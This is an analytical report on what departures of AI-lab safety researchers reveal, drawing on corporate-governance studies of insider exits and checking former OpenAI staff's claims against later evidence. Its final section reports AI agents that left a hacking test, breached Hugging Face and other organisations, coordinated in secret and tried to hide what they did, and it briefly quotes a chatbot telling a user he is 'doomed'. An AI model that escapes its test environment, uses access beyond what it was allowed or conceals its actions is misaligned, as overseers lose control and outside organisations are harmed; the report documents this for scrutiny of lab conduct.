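Zarkesh's opinion changed most after he left. He says he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and was surprised by how far his perspective shifted. He now thinks he had been "far too cynical" about Altman. He also cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally guard these figures closely because they show rivals how quickly a lab is improving. Zarkesh calls the decision an olive branch and criticises Amodei for dismissing it in passing.

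He therefore names what changed his account, as a former employee who revises their account should. But most of his new information is about OpenAI and the wider industry. In the invented table, a person who lowers their estimate of the rival's risk from 40% to 20% switches from supporting Anthropic's race to opposing it, without learning anything new about Anthropic's conduct.

His new sources also had interests, since employees of rival labs would naturally present their companies in a good light to a former Anthropic researcher. Zarkesh points out that OpenAI may have published its losses because it would gain from limits based on them. The Chinese technology site IThome, relaying Business Insider, reports that he still sees historical reasons for Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI, which had seemed to him to take some risks too lightly. His kinder view of OpenAI also needs to be weighed against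 its dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn and its exit agreements, which once required silence.

Zarkesh's letter is mainly about a disagreement over strategy. But much of it is specific to Anthropic, so it is more informative about the company than Coxon's statement that nobody in the race is responsible. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic's staff should expect to keep finding good reasons to relax any rule that slows them down.

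### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans to adopt as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Anthropic's policy page, the new version is built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, in which the company publishes its safety plans and its assessment of the dangers.

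The argument that this was a revised strategy starts from the pledge's purpose, which was to make a catastrophe less likely. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up with the same dangerous systems, built by people who worried about them less. Amodei gives this reason for opposing a pause in general. If a company learns that following a rule would defeat the rule's purpose, it should change the rule. Anthropic did so publicly, in a document whose version number shows that it had changed before. The rewrite also gave outsiders a published Risk Report, which they can read whether or not the company ever pauses. Anthropic later voluntarily delayed a training run.

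The argument that Anthropic broke its promise is that the pledge to pause was valuable only because the company might one day be tempted to carry on without adequate safeguards, most predictably when a competitor was close behind. Under the new condition, the company drops the commitment in exactly that situation. In a close race no lab has a significant lead, so a rule of this kind would hardly ever require anyone to stop. If every lab adopted it, all of them might carry on even though each would have preferred to pause together.

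This argument is stronger because people relied on the pledge. It may have led researchers to choose Anthropic over other labs, since Amodei says that responsible practices attract many recruits. Anthropic's commitments have therefore helped it hire, and it keeps those employees after withdrawing one of the commitments.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and Google's removal of the weapons prohibitions from its AI principles were changes of strategy, not misconduct. Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, and Zarkesh does not allege that, before doing so, it continued work that the old policy would have stopped. This judgment of Anthropic would change if a former employee with first-hand knowledge reported that staff had concluded, before the rewrite, that the old policy was about to require a pause, or if managers had kept using the pledge to recruit people after deciding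 to drop it.

The exit dates don't fill this gap. Sharma left 15 days before the new version took effect, but he did not name the policy as his reason, so linking the two would be a guess. Coxon arrived in May, after the pledge had gone, so he can't have joined in reliance on it. Zarkesh joined while it was in force and stayed about six months after its removal, so it was probably one reason among several.

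An honest withdrawal should reduce confidence in the company's other promises less if trustworthy companies often make such withdrawals. Suppose an outsider was 80% sure that Anthropic keeps its promises even when that requires sacrifices. If a company like that had a 20% chance of withdrawing this pledge for good reasons, and a company that abandons such promises had an 80% chance of withdrawing it, the outsider's confidence should fall to 50%. The delayed training run is a reason to raise it again, though it shows that the company is willing to make sacrifices, not that it habitually keeps its promises.

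In November Amodei, who believes AI can be built safely, promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the old pledge depended on whether particular safeguards were adequate, which an outsider could at least try to assess. At Anthropic, doubting that AI can be built safely would mean doubting the whole enterprise. thezvi saw no explanation of why Amodei expects he would notice the problem and then stop.

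thezvi also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, alongside its scaling policy. He takes this as proof that the company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company would be unwise to put every ambition into a document that regulators can enforce. Either way, an outsider who hears that Anthropic has broken a safety commitment should ask which document contains it, because the answer may decide whether the charge is one of illegality.

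Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions without a resignation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Infobae reports that they may publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi called the commitment excellent but says that the labs have since given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

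## What insider exits predict in other industries

Embedded evaluators are new to AI labs, but other companies have long had people whose jobs give them inside knowledge. Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for it, auditors check its accounts, and finance chiefs prepare them. Thousands of these people have left their posts, and researchers can compare their exits with what happened next, such as whether the company had to correct its published accounts (a restatement) or was sued by its shareholders.

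### Directors who leave early

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed independent directors at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010 and counted 7,154 departures. In an average year, about 37% of the companies lost at least one, mostly through routine retirement. Investors could therefore learn very little just from hearing that a director had left.

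To find the departures that might mean something, Fahlenbrach and colleagues built a statistical model that estimated each director's chance of leaving from factors such as age, other jobs, meeting attendance and the company's recent performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had given the director a better than 75% chance of staying another year. About 30% of departures were surprises. The table shows their estimates of how much more likely bad events became in the 12 months after a surprise departure.

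| Event | Average yearly risk | Increase after a surprise exit |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement involving irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Expected departures predicted none of these events. When the researchers pooled all departures without separating the surprises, the link disappeared.

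The increases are modest evidence, though they look large in relative terms (0.4 points is about a quarter of 1.57%). A rise from 18.8% to 21.9% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and the ratios for the other rows are between 1.1 and 1.3. An outsider who was 20% sure that a company was in trouble should move to about 23% after a surprise exit. Also, most of the bad events were falls in the share price, which can happen to a well-behaved company, and the lawsuits only alleged fraud.

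A director's exit might come before trouble because the director saw the trouble coming, or because the board worked worse without them. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at 124 directors who died in office. A death doesn't reflect a director's view of the company's prospects, so if losing a director caused trouble, these companies should have suffered too. Their profits did not fall and bad events in general did not become more common, so the directors who resigned had probably anticipated the trouble. But the sample was small, and the test did not rule out that losing a director contributed to extreme falls in the share price.

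Since August 2004, US companies have had to announce directors' departures, normally within four business days, but these announcements rarely help investors understand why a director left. In a sample of 361 announcements that did not coincide with other company news, companies attributed only two of the surprise departures to a disagreement with management. For most, they gave no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments. Yet in a 2009 survey, 26% of directors who had resigned or were planning to do so gave worry about personal liability and reputation as a reason.

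Share prices fell by roughly 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcement of a surprise exit, but the companies underperformed for the following year, so investors' first reaction was too small. A courteous exit can evidently be informative if outsiders have another way of knowing it was unexpected.

### Auditors and finance chiefs

An auditor who resigns gives up a client's fees, which makes the resignation a costly signal in Spence's sense. But auditors also have innocent reasons to leave. *Auditor resignations* (Shu, 2000) tested whether auditors resign because they fear being sued over the client's accounts or because the client no longer suits the audit firm. Resignations were more common in both situations, but the evidence suggested that changes in the audit firm were the more likely driver, which makes many of these exits the auditing equivalent of mission mismatch. Investors still marked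 down the client's shares, by an amount that varied with the risk of litigation.

Auditors seem more willing than directors to disclose a disagreement when they resign. In *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?*, Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005) studied 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998, about a quarter of which came with a disclosed disagreement over accounting. A stated dispute gives investors a specific item to check in the accounts.

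It matters whether an auditor resigns before or after bad news becomes public. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that a restatement greatly raises the odds that the auditor resigns, especially when it involves fraud or turns a reported profit into a loss. An auditor who leaves after such an announcement is reacting to news that investors already have. *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations* notes that researchers generally regard the clients that auditors abandon as risky, but know little about what follows the resignation.

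The date on which a company fires its auditor can also help predict restatements. According to *Investors*, from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens found that the odds of a restatement over the next two years doubled if a company dismissed its auditor after the second quarter of its financial year. Auditors are usually hired for a full year, so a late dismissal means the company has reversed its own choice. Roddel (2021) reported in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* that the reasons companies must file with the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did not help forecast restatements.

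Research summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010) compared companies that manipulated their accounts with similar companies that didn't. The manipulators had lost significantly more finance chiefs in the three years before the manipulation began. The researchers think this is because a finance chief who refuses a chief executive's request to manipulate the accounts may lose the job. If so, the exit helps make the wrongdoing possible, because the company can replace the finance chief with someone who will agree to it. Hirschman similarly worried about organisations losing their most demanding members.

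Audit Analytics' *CFO and Auditor Departures Near Restatements* (2011) reports that about 24% of companies lose a finance chief or an auditor in a given year, compared with about 37% of those that file a restatement. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, but this overstates how well exits predict restatements. The study counted finance chiefs who left between three months before the restatement and nine months after it, and many of them presumably left because of it. Companies also described nearly all these exits as resignations, but a finance chief who is about to be fired can often negotiate that description.

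Losing a finance chief can itself harm a company. WashU Olin Business School's *Research* (2025) describes a study in which a finance chief's sudden death could double the likelihood of a restatement. Directors' deaths had no comparable effect, perhaps because directors supervise the accounts while finance chiefs produce them.

An early exit can also protect someone who is responsible for the trouble. SEC investigations usually begin in private, and *Jumping Ship* (2025) found that chief executives left more often while the public did not know about them. When an investigation later became public, the extra departures came in the months before the news. When it never did, they came soon after the investigation began. The chief executives who left found new jobs as often as their peers at companies that the SEC had not investigated.

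### What ordinary employees reveal

Some employees learn about misconduct in the course of their work. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

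They attribute this to the effort of finding fraud. A regulator has to search for it, while an employee may come across it without looking. Employees still take a risk by speaking up. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of those who were named, 82% said that they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result. These people mostly left as a consequence of speaking up, whereas researchers such as Coxon resigned so that they could speak.

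Financial rewards clearly made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Such claims are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. The researchers found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. New York City's proposal to share fines with whistleblowers at AI companies therefore has better evidence behind it than legal protection alone, at least where the employer has broken a law.

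Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that came to light, but that figure doesn't measure how often an employee's complaint or departure points to a fraud. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. All the cases in it settled before a verdict, so some may have involved negligence rather than fraud.

Stock options may keep employees quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary staff more options while misreporting than they did in their honest years, and more than other companies did. Fortune (2017) put the increase at 14%, in a sample of 663 companies that had faced lawsuits over their accounts. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

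This is the best evidence from outside AI that equity buys silence, which matters for how outsiders interpret the silence of lab staff who stay. In a published discussion of the paper, however, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". One innocent explanation is that companies tend to hire more while they are overstating their results, and a growing company may grant more options without wanting to silence anyone.

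Some employees leave quietly instead. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* covers 374 restatements announced between 2007 and 2015. It estimates staff turnover from the stock options that employees gave up when they left, and compares each company with itself in the three years before the misreporting started. Turnover was about 13% higher while the misreporting was still hidden and about 30% higher after the restatement. The researchers describe the 13% result as only "some evidence".

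If 100 in every 1,000 employees would normally leave in a year, a 13% increase means 113 leave. An outsider would struggle to notice the difference, and the likelihood ratio for any one departure is only about 1.13. Long-serving staff seemed to react more strongly, as one would expect if they understood the company better.

What employees write about a company may be a more useful sign of misconduct than whether they leave. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes research in which employees' ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years of hidden misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older employees, probable managers and people working in the same state as the headquarters. Other staff seem to have learned of the misconduct only when the public did.

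In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) tried to predict misconduct from the words in anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. According to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, they used reviews of more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016 and matched over 11,500 words to later violations. Good Jobs First reports that the words linked to misconduct included "favoritism", "hostile", "harass" and "strict". The scores distinguished high-risk from low-risk companies. They also detected problems at Wells Fargo, which regulators caught in 2016 opening two million fake accounts.

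Campbell and Shang could test their scores only against detected violations. A company that hides its misconduct well would count as innocent, and a heavily inspected one might look worse than it is. Still, reviews have an advantage over resignation letters because thousands of ordinary employees write them, so no single author's motives matter much.

### Enron and Theranos

Jeffrey Skilling resigned as chief executive of Enron, a Texas energy company, on 14 August 2001. He had held the post for six months and cited personal reasons. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

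In August, outsiders could see an abrupt exit from Enron, a weak explanation and a share price that had more than halved in a year. Any reasonable model would have classed the departure as a surprise. Insiders knew much more. The day after the exit, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, sent the chairman, Kenneth Lay, an unsigned letter saying she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She still worked at Enron and knew about the partnerships it had used to make its accounts look better.

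Outsiders also had better evidence than the resignation. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, rather than Watkins, with starting Enron's exposure. In September 2000, almost a year before Skilling left, the newspaper questioned how energy traders calculated their profits. An investor who followed up that article could have examined the accounts without guessing at anyone's motives. A jury convicted Skilling of conspiracy and fraud in 2006, so he was not a worried insider fleeing other people's misconduct.

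Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, junior laboratory employees at the blood-testing start-up Theranos, quit in 2014 after managers dismissed their concerns about the accuracy of its tests. Their evidence was strong because they had seen the test results themselves. But outsiders saw at most two young employees leaving a company with hundreds of staff, and could not have inferred from this that the tests were unreliable. The public learned of the problems in October 2015, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation that drew on accounts from former employees. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

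Both stories make departures look like reliable warnings because both companies collapsed. Departures that aren't followed by a scandal get less attention, but the study of directors includes them. It covers about 1,900 company-years with at least one surprise departure. At a risk of roughly 2%, about 40 of these would have been followed within a year by a restatement involving irregularities, and about 1,850 would not.

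Searching backwards from a scandal creates a similar illusion, because directors often leave honest companies too. If 37% of companies lose an independent director each year, and departures in one year don't affect the odds in the next, about 75% will lose at least one over three years. A journalist who looks into the past three years of any company, disgraced or honest, will usually find a director who left.

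### When a warning doubles a small risk

Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies, or 3%, are secretly committing fraud. A warning sign, such as an unexpected exit, appears at 100 of the 1,000, and 6 of those 100 are committing fraud. The risk at a company with the sign is 6%, double the average.

Even so, 94 of the 100 companies with the sign are innocent, and 24 of the 30 guilty companies don't have it.

The sign is still useful for deciding which companies to look at more closely. A regulator with time to inspect 100 companies would find 6 frauds by choosing those with the sign, compared with about 3 by choosing at random. But the sign is too weak to justify concluding that a particular company committed fraud.

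The share of flagged companies that are innocent depends heavily on the starting risk. The table shows this for three starting risks, using a sign with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

| Risk before the sign | Risk after the sign | Innocent companies per 100 with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 94 |
| 15% | 26% | 74 |
| 20% | 33% | 67 |

The 15% row roughly matches Dyck, Morse and Zingales's later estimate of fraud at large listed US companies between 1996 and 2004, which includes undetected fraud. The 20% row uses the invented figure for AI labs from earlier examples. The real figure for labs is unknown and may be higher than the figure for corporate fraud, because misconduct also includes breaking promises and misleading staff. There are too few frontier labs to estimate it by counting.

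### What carries over to AI labs

The clearest lesson from the research on directors is to ask whether an exit was surprising. A researcher who resigns just after a large block of shares vests, or when a rival is recruiting half the team, is doing what many contented employees would do. Coxon left shortly before his first shares vested, with a transfer to safety work already arranged, which would count as a surprise in any sensible model. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could build their model because companies publish the names of their directors every year. Labs don't publish lists of their safety researchers, so outsiders have to use scattered facts to judge whether an exit was expected.

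Most of the ratios calculated from these studies lie between about 1.1, for an ordinary employee's departure, and about 1.5, for the loss of a finance chief or an auditor. The ratio is about 2 when an auditor is dismissed late, but the company makes that decision, not the auditor. The ratio of 2 that earlier examples used for a safety researcher's exit therefore looks too high if outsiders know only that the person left. It may be reasonable if the researcher gives detailed reasons, which departing directors almost never do.

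Finance chiefs' deaths suggest that losing safety staff may itself make a lab less safe, whatever their reasons for leaving. In this respect, a safety researcher who runs tests or builds safeguards is more like a finance chief than a director. A lab could do nothing wrong until its best people left and then make mistakes because nobody replaced them, so trouble after an exit does not always mean that the person who left saw it coming.

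The comparison also fails in other ways. Directors of US companies have legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and the company has to announce their exits. Safety researchers have no such duty to the public, and the lab doesn't have to announce when they leave. Anthropic's stock-market listing presumably requires it to disclose the exits of its directors and its most senior officers, but a team leader such as Sharma could still leave without any filing.

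The studies could also check exits against restatements, settlements and regulators' findings. These are imperfect records of misconduct, but they let researchers count how often an exit came before a real problem. A lab's reckless decision won't appear in a restatement, and no court can rule on whether the lab should be racing to superintelligence. If a researcher leaves because they expect a catastrophe in five years, the lab may never break a law, and a year without a catastrophe is hardly evidence that the researcher was wrong. A year without trouble after a director's exit is much better evidence that nothing was wrong, because accounting problems tend to surface sooner.

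Enron's insiders were worried about false accounts, which were already illegal and which investigators could later examine. The law barely covers what worried many of the researchers who left AI labs, so labs can't treat a clean legal record as proof that those researchers were mistaken, and critics can't cite Enron's collapse to support a warning about AI. The nearest equivalent to a false account at an AI lab is a false statement about its own safety work, such as a claim that it ran a test or kept a commitment. When a departing researcher disputes a statement like that, documents, colleagues or regulators may eventually show who was right.

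## How leavers' claims held up

When researchers left OpenAI in 2024, outsiders could not check most of what they said about the company. Since then, journalists have interviewed their colleagues, Microsoft has changed its account of one test, and former executives have testified in court. Several of the researchers' claims, and the companies' replies, can now be compared with later evidence.

### How to keep score

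Suppose 20 leavers each make ten predictions, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true by luck. About 20 of the 200 will come true. Someone who starts from those 20 events and looks for a person who predicted them will always find one, and will miss the other 180 predictions. A fair scorer therefore lists what leavers said, using reports from the time, before looking up what happened. Nobody seems to have done this in 2024, and anyone who compiles a list in late 2026 already knows some of the outcomes. The best remedy is to include claims that now look wrong.

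The scorer should then separate facts, judgements and forecasts. In his resignation posts, Leike made a factual claim, that his team was short of computing power, and a judgement, that safety had lost out to products. Evidence of the shortage doesn't settle whether his judgement was right.

Vague claims, such as Sharma's remark about pressure on staff, should stay on the list. If a scorer dropped them all, a leaver who made ten vague accusations and one precise, correct one would have a perfect record.

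Each claim gets one of four ratings:

- **Confirmed:** someone other than the leaver supports it, for example through a document, a company's admission or several colleagues' accounts.
- **Partly confirmed:** the evidence supports only part of the claim, or is too thin to settle it.
- **Contradicted:** good evidence shows that it was wrong.
- **Open:** its date hasn't arrived, it is too vague to test, or the evidence is mostly one person's word.

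The companies' statements should be tested the same way. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed, and the directors who lost the 2023 boardroom fight were not leavers in the sense used here. Their accounts count as evidence, but their claims are not rated.

### Leike and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is computing power). Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving the team and folding its work into other research. Leike still seemed to hope the company would do better, since he ended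 by telling its staff that he was counting on them.

Four days after the resignation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it had never received anything close to 20%. They also said that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

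The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost the influence of Sutskever, who had voted for the removal. One said the team had been short from the start. The first account suggests that the team suffered because of office politics, and the second that OpenAI never took the pledge very seriously. Both support Leike's claim about the shortage.

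OpenAI's pledge was loosely worded, so it is harder to say whether the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. The table compares that figure with the readings of the 20% that Kahn's source described.

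| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year, as a share of compute held in July 2023 | Would 1–2% of the company's compute satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | No |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Only if total compute had grown at least 2.5 times |
| 1–2% for three years, most of it in the fourth | 1–2% | Yes |

OpenAI therefore has a possible defence, since the team got about what the promise required on the most generous reading. But the company dissolved the team in its first year, so the large final allocation never came. The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, OpenAI wasn't following a back-loaded plan. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests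 that some staff stayed partly because of the promise.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and said they needed to keep improving their safety work, but did not address the shortage. In 2026 the company disputed a narrower claim, that it had reserved its better chips for profitable work.

Leike's claim about compute is confirmed. The team had only about 25 people, so Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may overlap, but even six out of 25 is a lot.

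Other accounts partly confirm his judgement about safety and products. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI and left when the company dissolved her team, testified in 2026 that the company had shifted its focus from research towards products. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." But Altman and Brockman had a different idea of safety work, and wanted rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building rather than theory about much more powerful ones. A researcher who agreed with them might not have seen the shrinking of the Superalignment team as a loss for safety.

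### GPT-4 in India

In June 2024 the New York Times reported the complaints of Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI staff. Platformer thought the article had little substance, because Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was second-hand. He said some of his colleagues thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. The company denied this.

Some evidence already supported his claim. Fortune (2023) had found a post on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. A user in India wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told them, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. So the company had probably tested a chatbot in India, although the post did not show which model the chatbot used or whether anyone had approved the test.

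Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, so its approval mattered. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Also in 2023, Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing.

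According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests in India did not involve GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did. Madhyamam also reports that the tests bypassed the joint board and that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft's 2023 statement may still have been literally true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its wider release, but readers would have assumed that the review came before the public used the model.

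Kokotajlo's claim is therefore confirmed, although he was passing on what colleagues believed. It held up partly because he didn't claim to have seen the test himself.

The episode is better evidence about Microsoft's conduct than about OpenAI's. The New Yorker reported that a director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the "breach" when an employee took her aside after a board meeting, and that Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was "just kind of completely ignored". But according to Madhyamam, Microsoft's test was not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time, so Altman's silence counts against him only if he had learned of the test by the time he briefed the board.

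Platformer's scepticism was reasonable on the day, but the company's denial should not have settled the matter. If an outsider was 50% sure of Kokotajlo's claim, and companies deny 95% of false allegations and 50% of true ones, the denial should have lowered the outsider's confidence to about 34%, which is still a substantial chance that the claim was true.

### Security and rushed testing

William Saunders said OpenAI's culture made thorough safety testing difficult. In 2024 the Sun Journal reported, citing three people, that OpenAI had pressed its safety testers to hurry so it could launch its model GPT-4o that May. A company representative said the testers had the full support of top executives, which could be true even if the testers had too little time. The report only partly confirms Saunders's claim because it concerned a single launch.

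Saunders also told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. The closest support is Aschenbrenner's account, which thezvi summarises. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says the company then gave him a formal warning, and later told him the memo was why it had dismissed him outright. His memo dealt with a different threat from the one Saunders described, and no published document shows what the access controls allowed, so Saunders's claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

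### What the court heard

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing AI company, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and witnesses testified under oath about some of the matters that leavers had raised. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, quoted McCauley's testimony that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati said she had worried about Altman telling one person one thing and another the opposite. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she accused Musk, not Altman, of creating chaos, but it also reports that she said Altman did not always tell the truth.

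Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported that several OpenAI witnesses rejected Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. One, its "chief futurist", said Musk had called him a "jackass" when he questioned Musk's own commitment to safety. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor.

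The verdict in *Musk v. Altman* doesn't help test the leavers' claims. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already told the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Testimony under oath can also be inexact. Piedmont Exedra reports Campbell as saying she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but the company had already done so in May. Either she or the reporter confused two events. On cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

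The most interesting new accusation came from outside the court, in notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI and that the New Yorker obtained. Anthropic's founders had previously explained their exit from OpenAI only in general terms. OpenAI's charter said that if another organisation came close to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Amodei made this clause his top condition for accepting Microsoft's investment in 2019. As the deal closed, he found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He says that Altman denied the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and that a colleague then confirmed it to Altman. Altman told the magazine that he doesn't remember this.

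If Amodei is right, he left over more than a change in the company's direction. But he now runs a rival, and the notes are his own. The claim will remain open until the contract or the unnamed colleague's account becomes public. The contract would show whether the provision existed, and the colleague could say what Altman did.

### Early dates for human-level AI

In June 2024, Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that AI would match humans at everything by 2027. Some people who work at the labs now expect similar dates. NDTV reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five, and that Turner says some experts inside the labs think it could come within nine months. These forecasts make Kokotajlo's less unusual than it was, but they don't show that it is correct.

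Kokotajlo's forecast will be hard to score even after its date has passed, partly because he could have meant the start of 2027 or the end. A 50% forecast also can't be right or wrong on its own. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, while a 10% forecast would score 0.01 if AGI didn't arrive in time and 0.81 if it did. Kokotajlo's forecast can therefore be judged only by comparing it with other people's forecasts of the same event.

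Coxon's warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is also unresolved, as is Hitzig's fear that later advertisements in ChatGPT would break OpenAI's rules.

### The agents that got out

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and others signed a letter that listed among AI's risks "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Two years later, AI agents entered real companies' systems without permission during tests. NDTV reports that about 700 OpenAI agents left a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. They were part of a group of about 1,200 that had coordinated in secret, and many tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

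OpenAI had lost control in a practical sense. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. But OpenAI had set the agents a dangerous task, a hacking test. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They were not pursuing a plan against humanity, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened.

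The incident therefore partly confirms the letter's warning. A lab did lose control of its systems, but that doesn't show the consequences could include extinction. No leaver seems to have predicted that hundreds of agents would break out of a test together. The incident doesn't confirm Saunders's claim about access controls either, because he was describing what human employees could have stolen two years earlier.

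The table uses invented figures to show how differently the same incidents bear on three claims.

| Claim | Belief before | Chance of such incidents if true | Chance if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs will struggle to control stronger AI | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2027 | 5% | 95% | 50% | 9% |
| OpenAI's managers misled staff about safety | 20% | 60% | 50% | 23% |

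The incidents support the general worry much more than the dated forecast, and they hardly affect the charge of misconduct. They also don't help distinguish between the labs, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had them. Turner told NDTV, "We're saying there's smoke because there's smoke", and he is right about the general worry.

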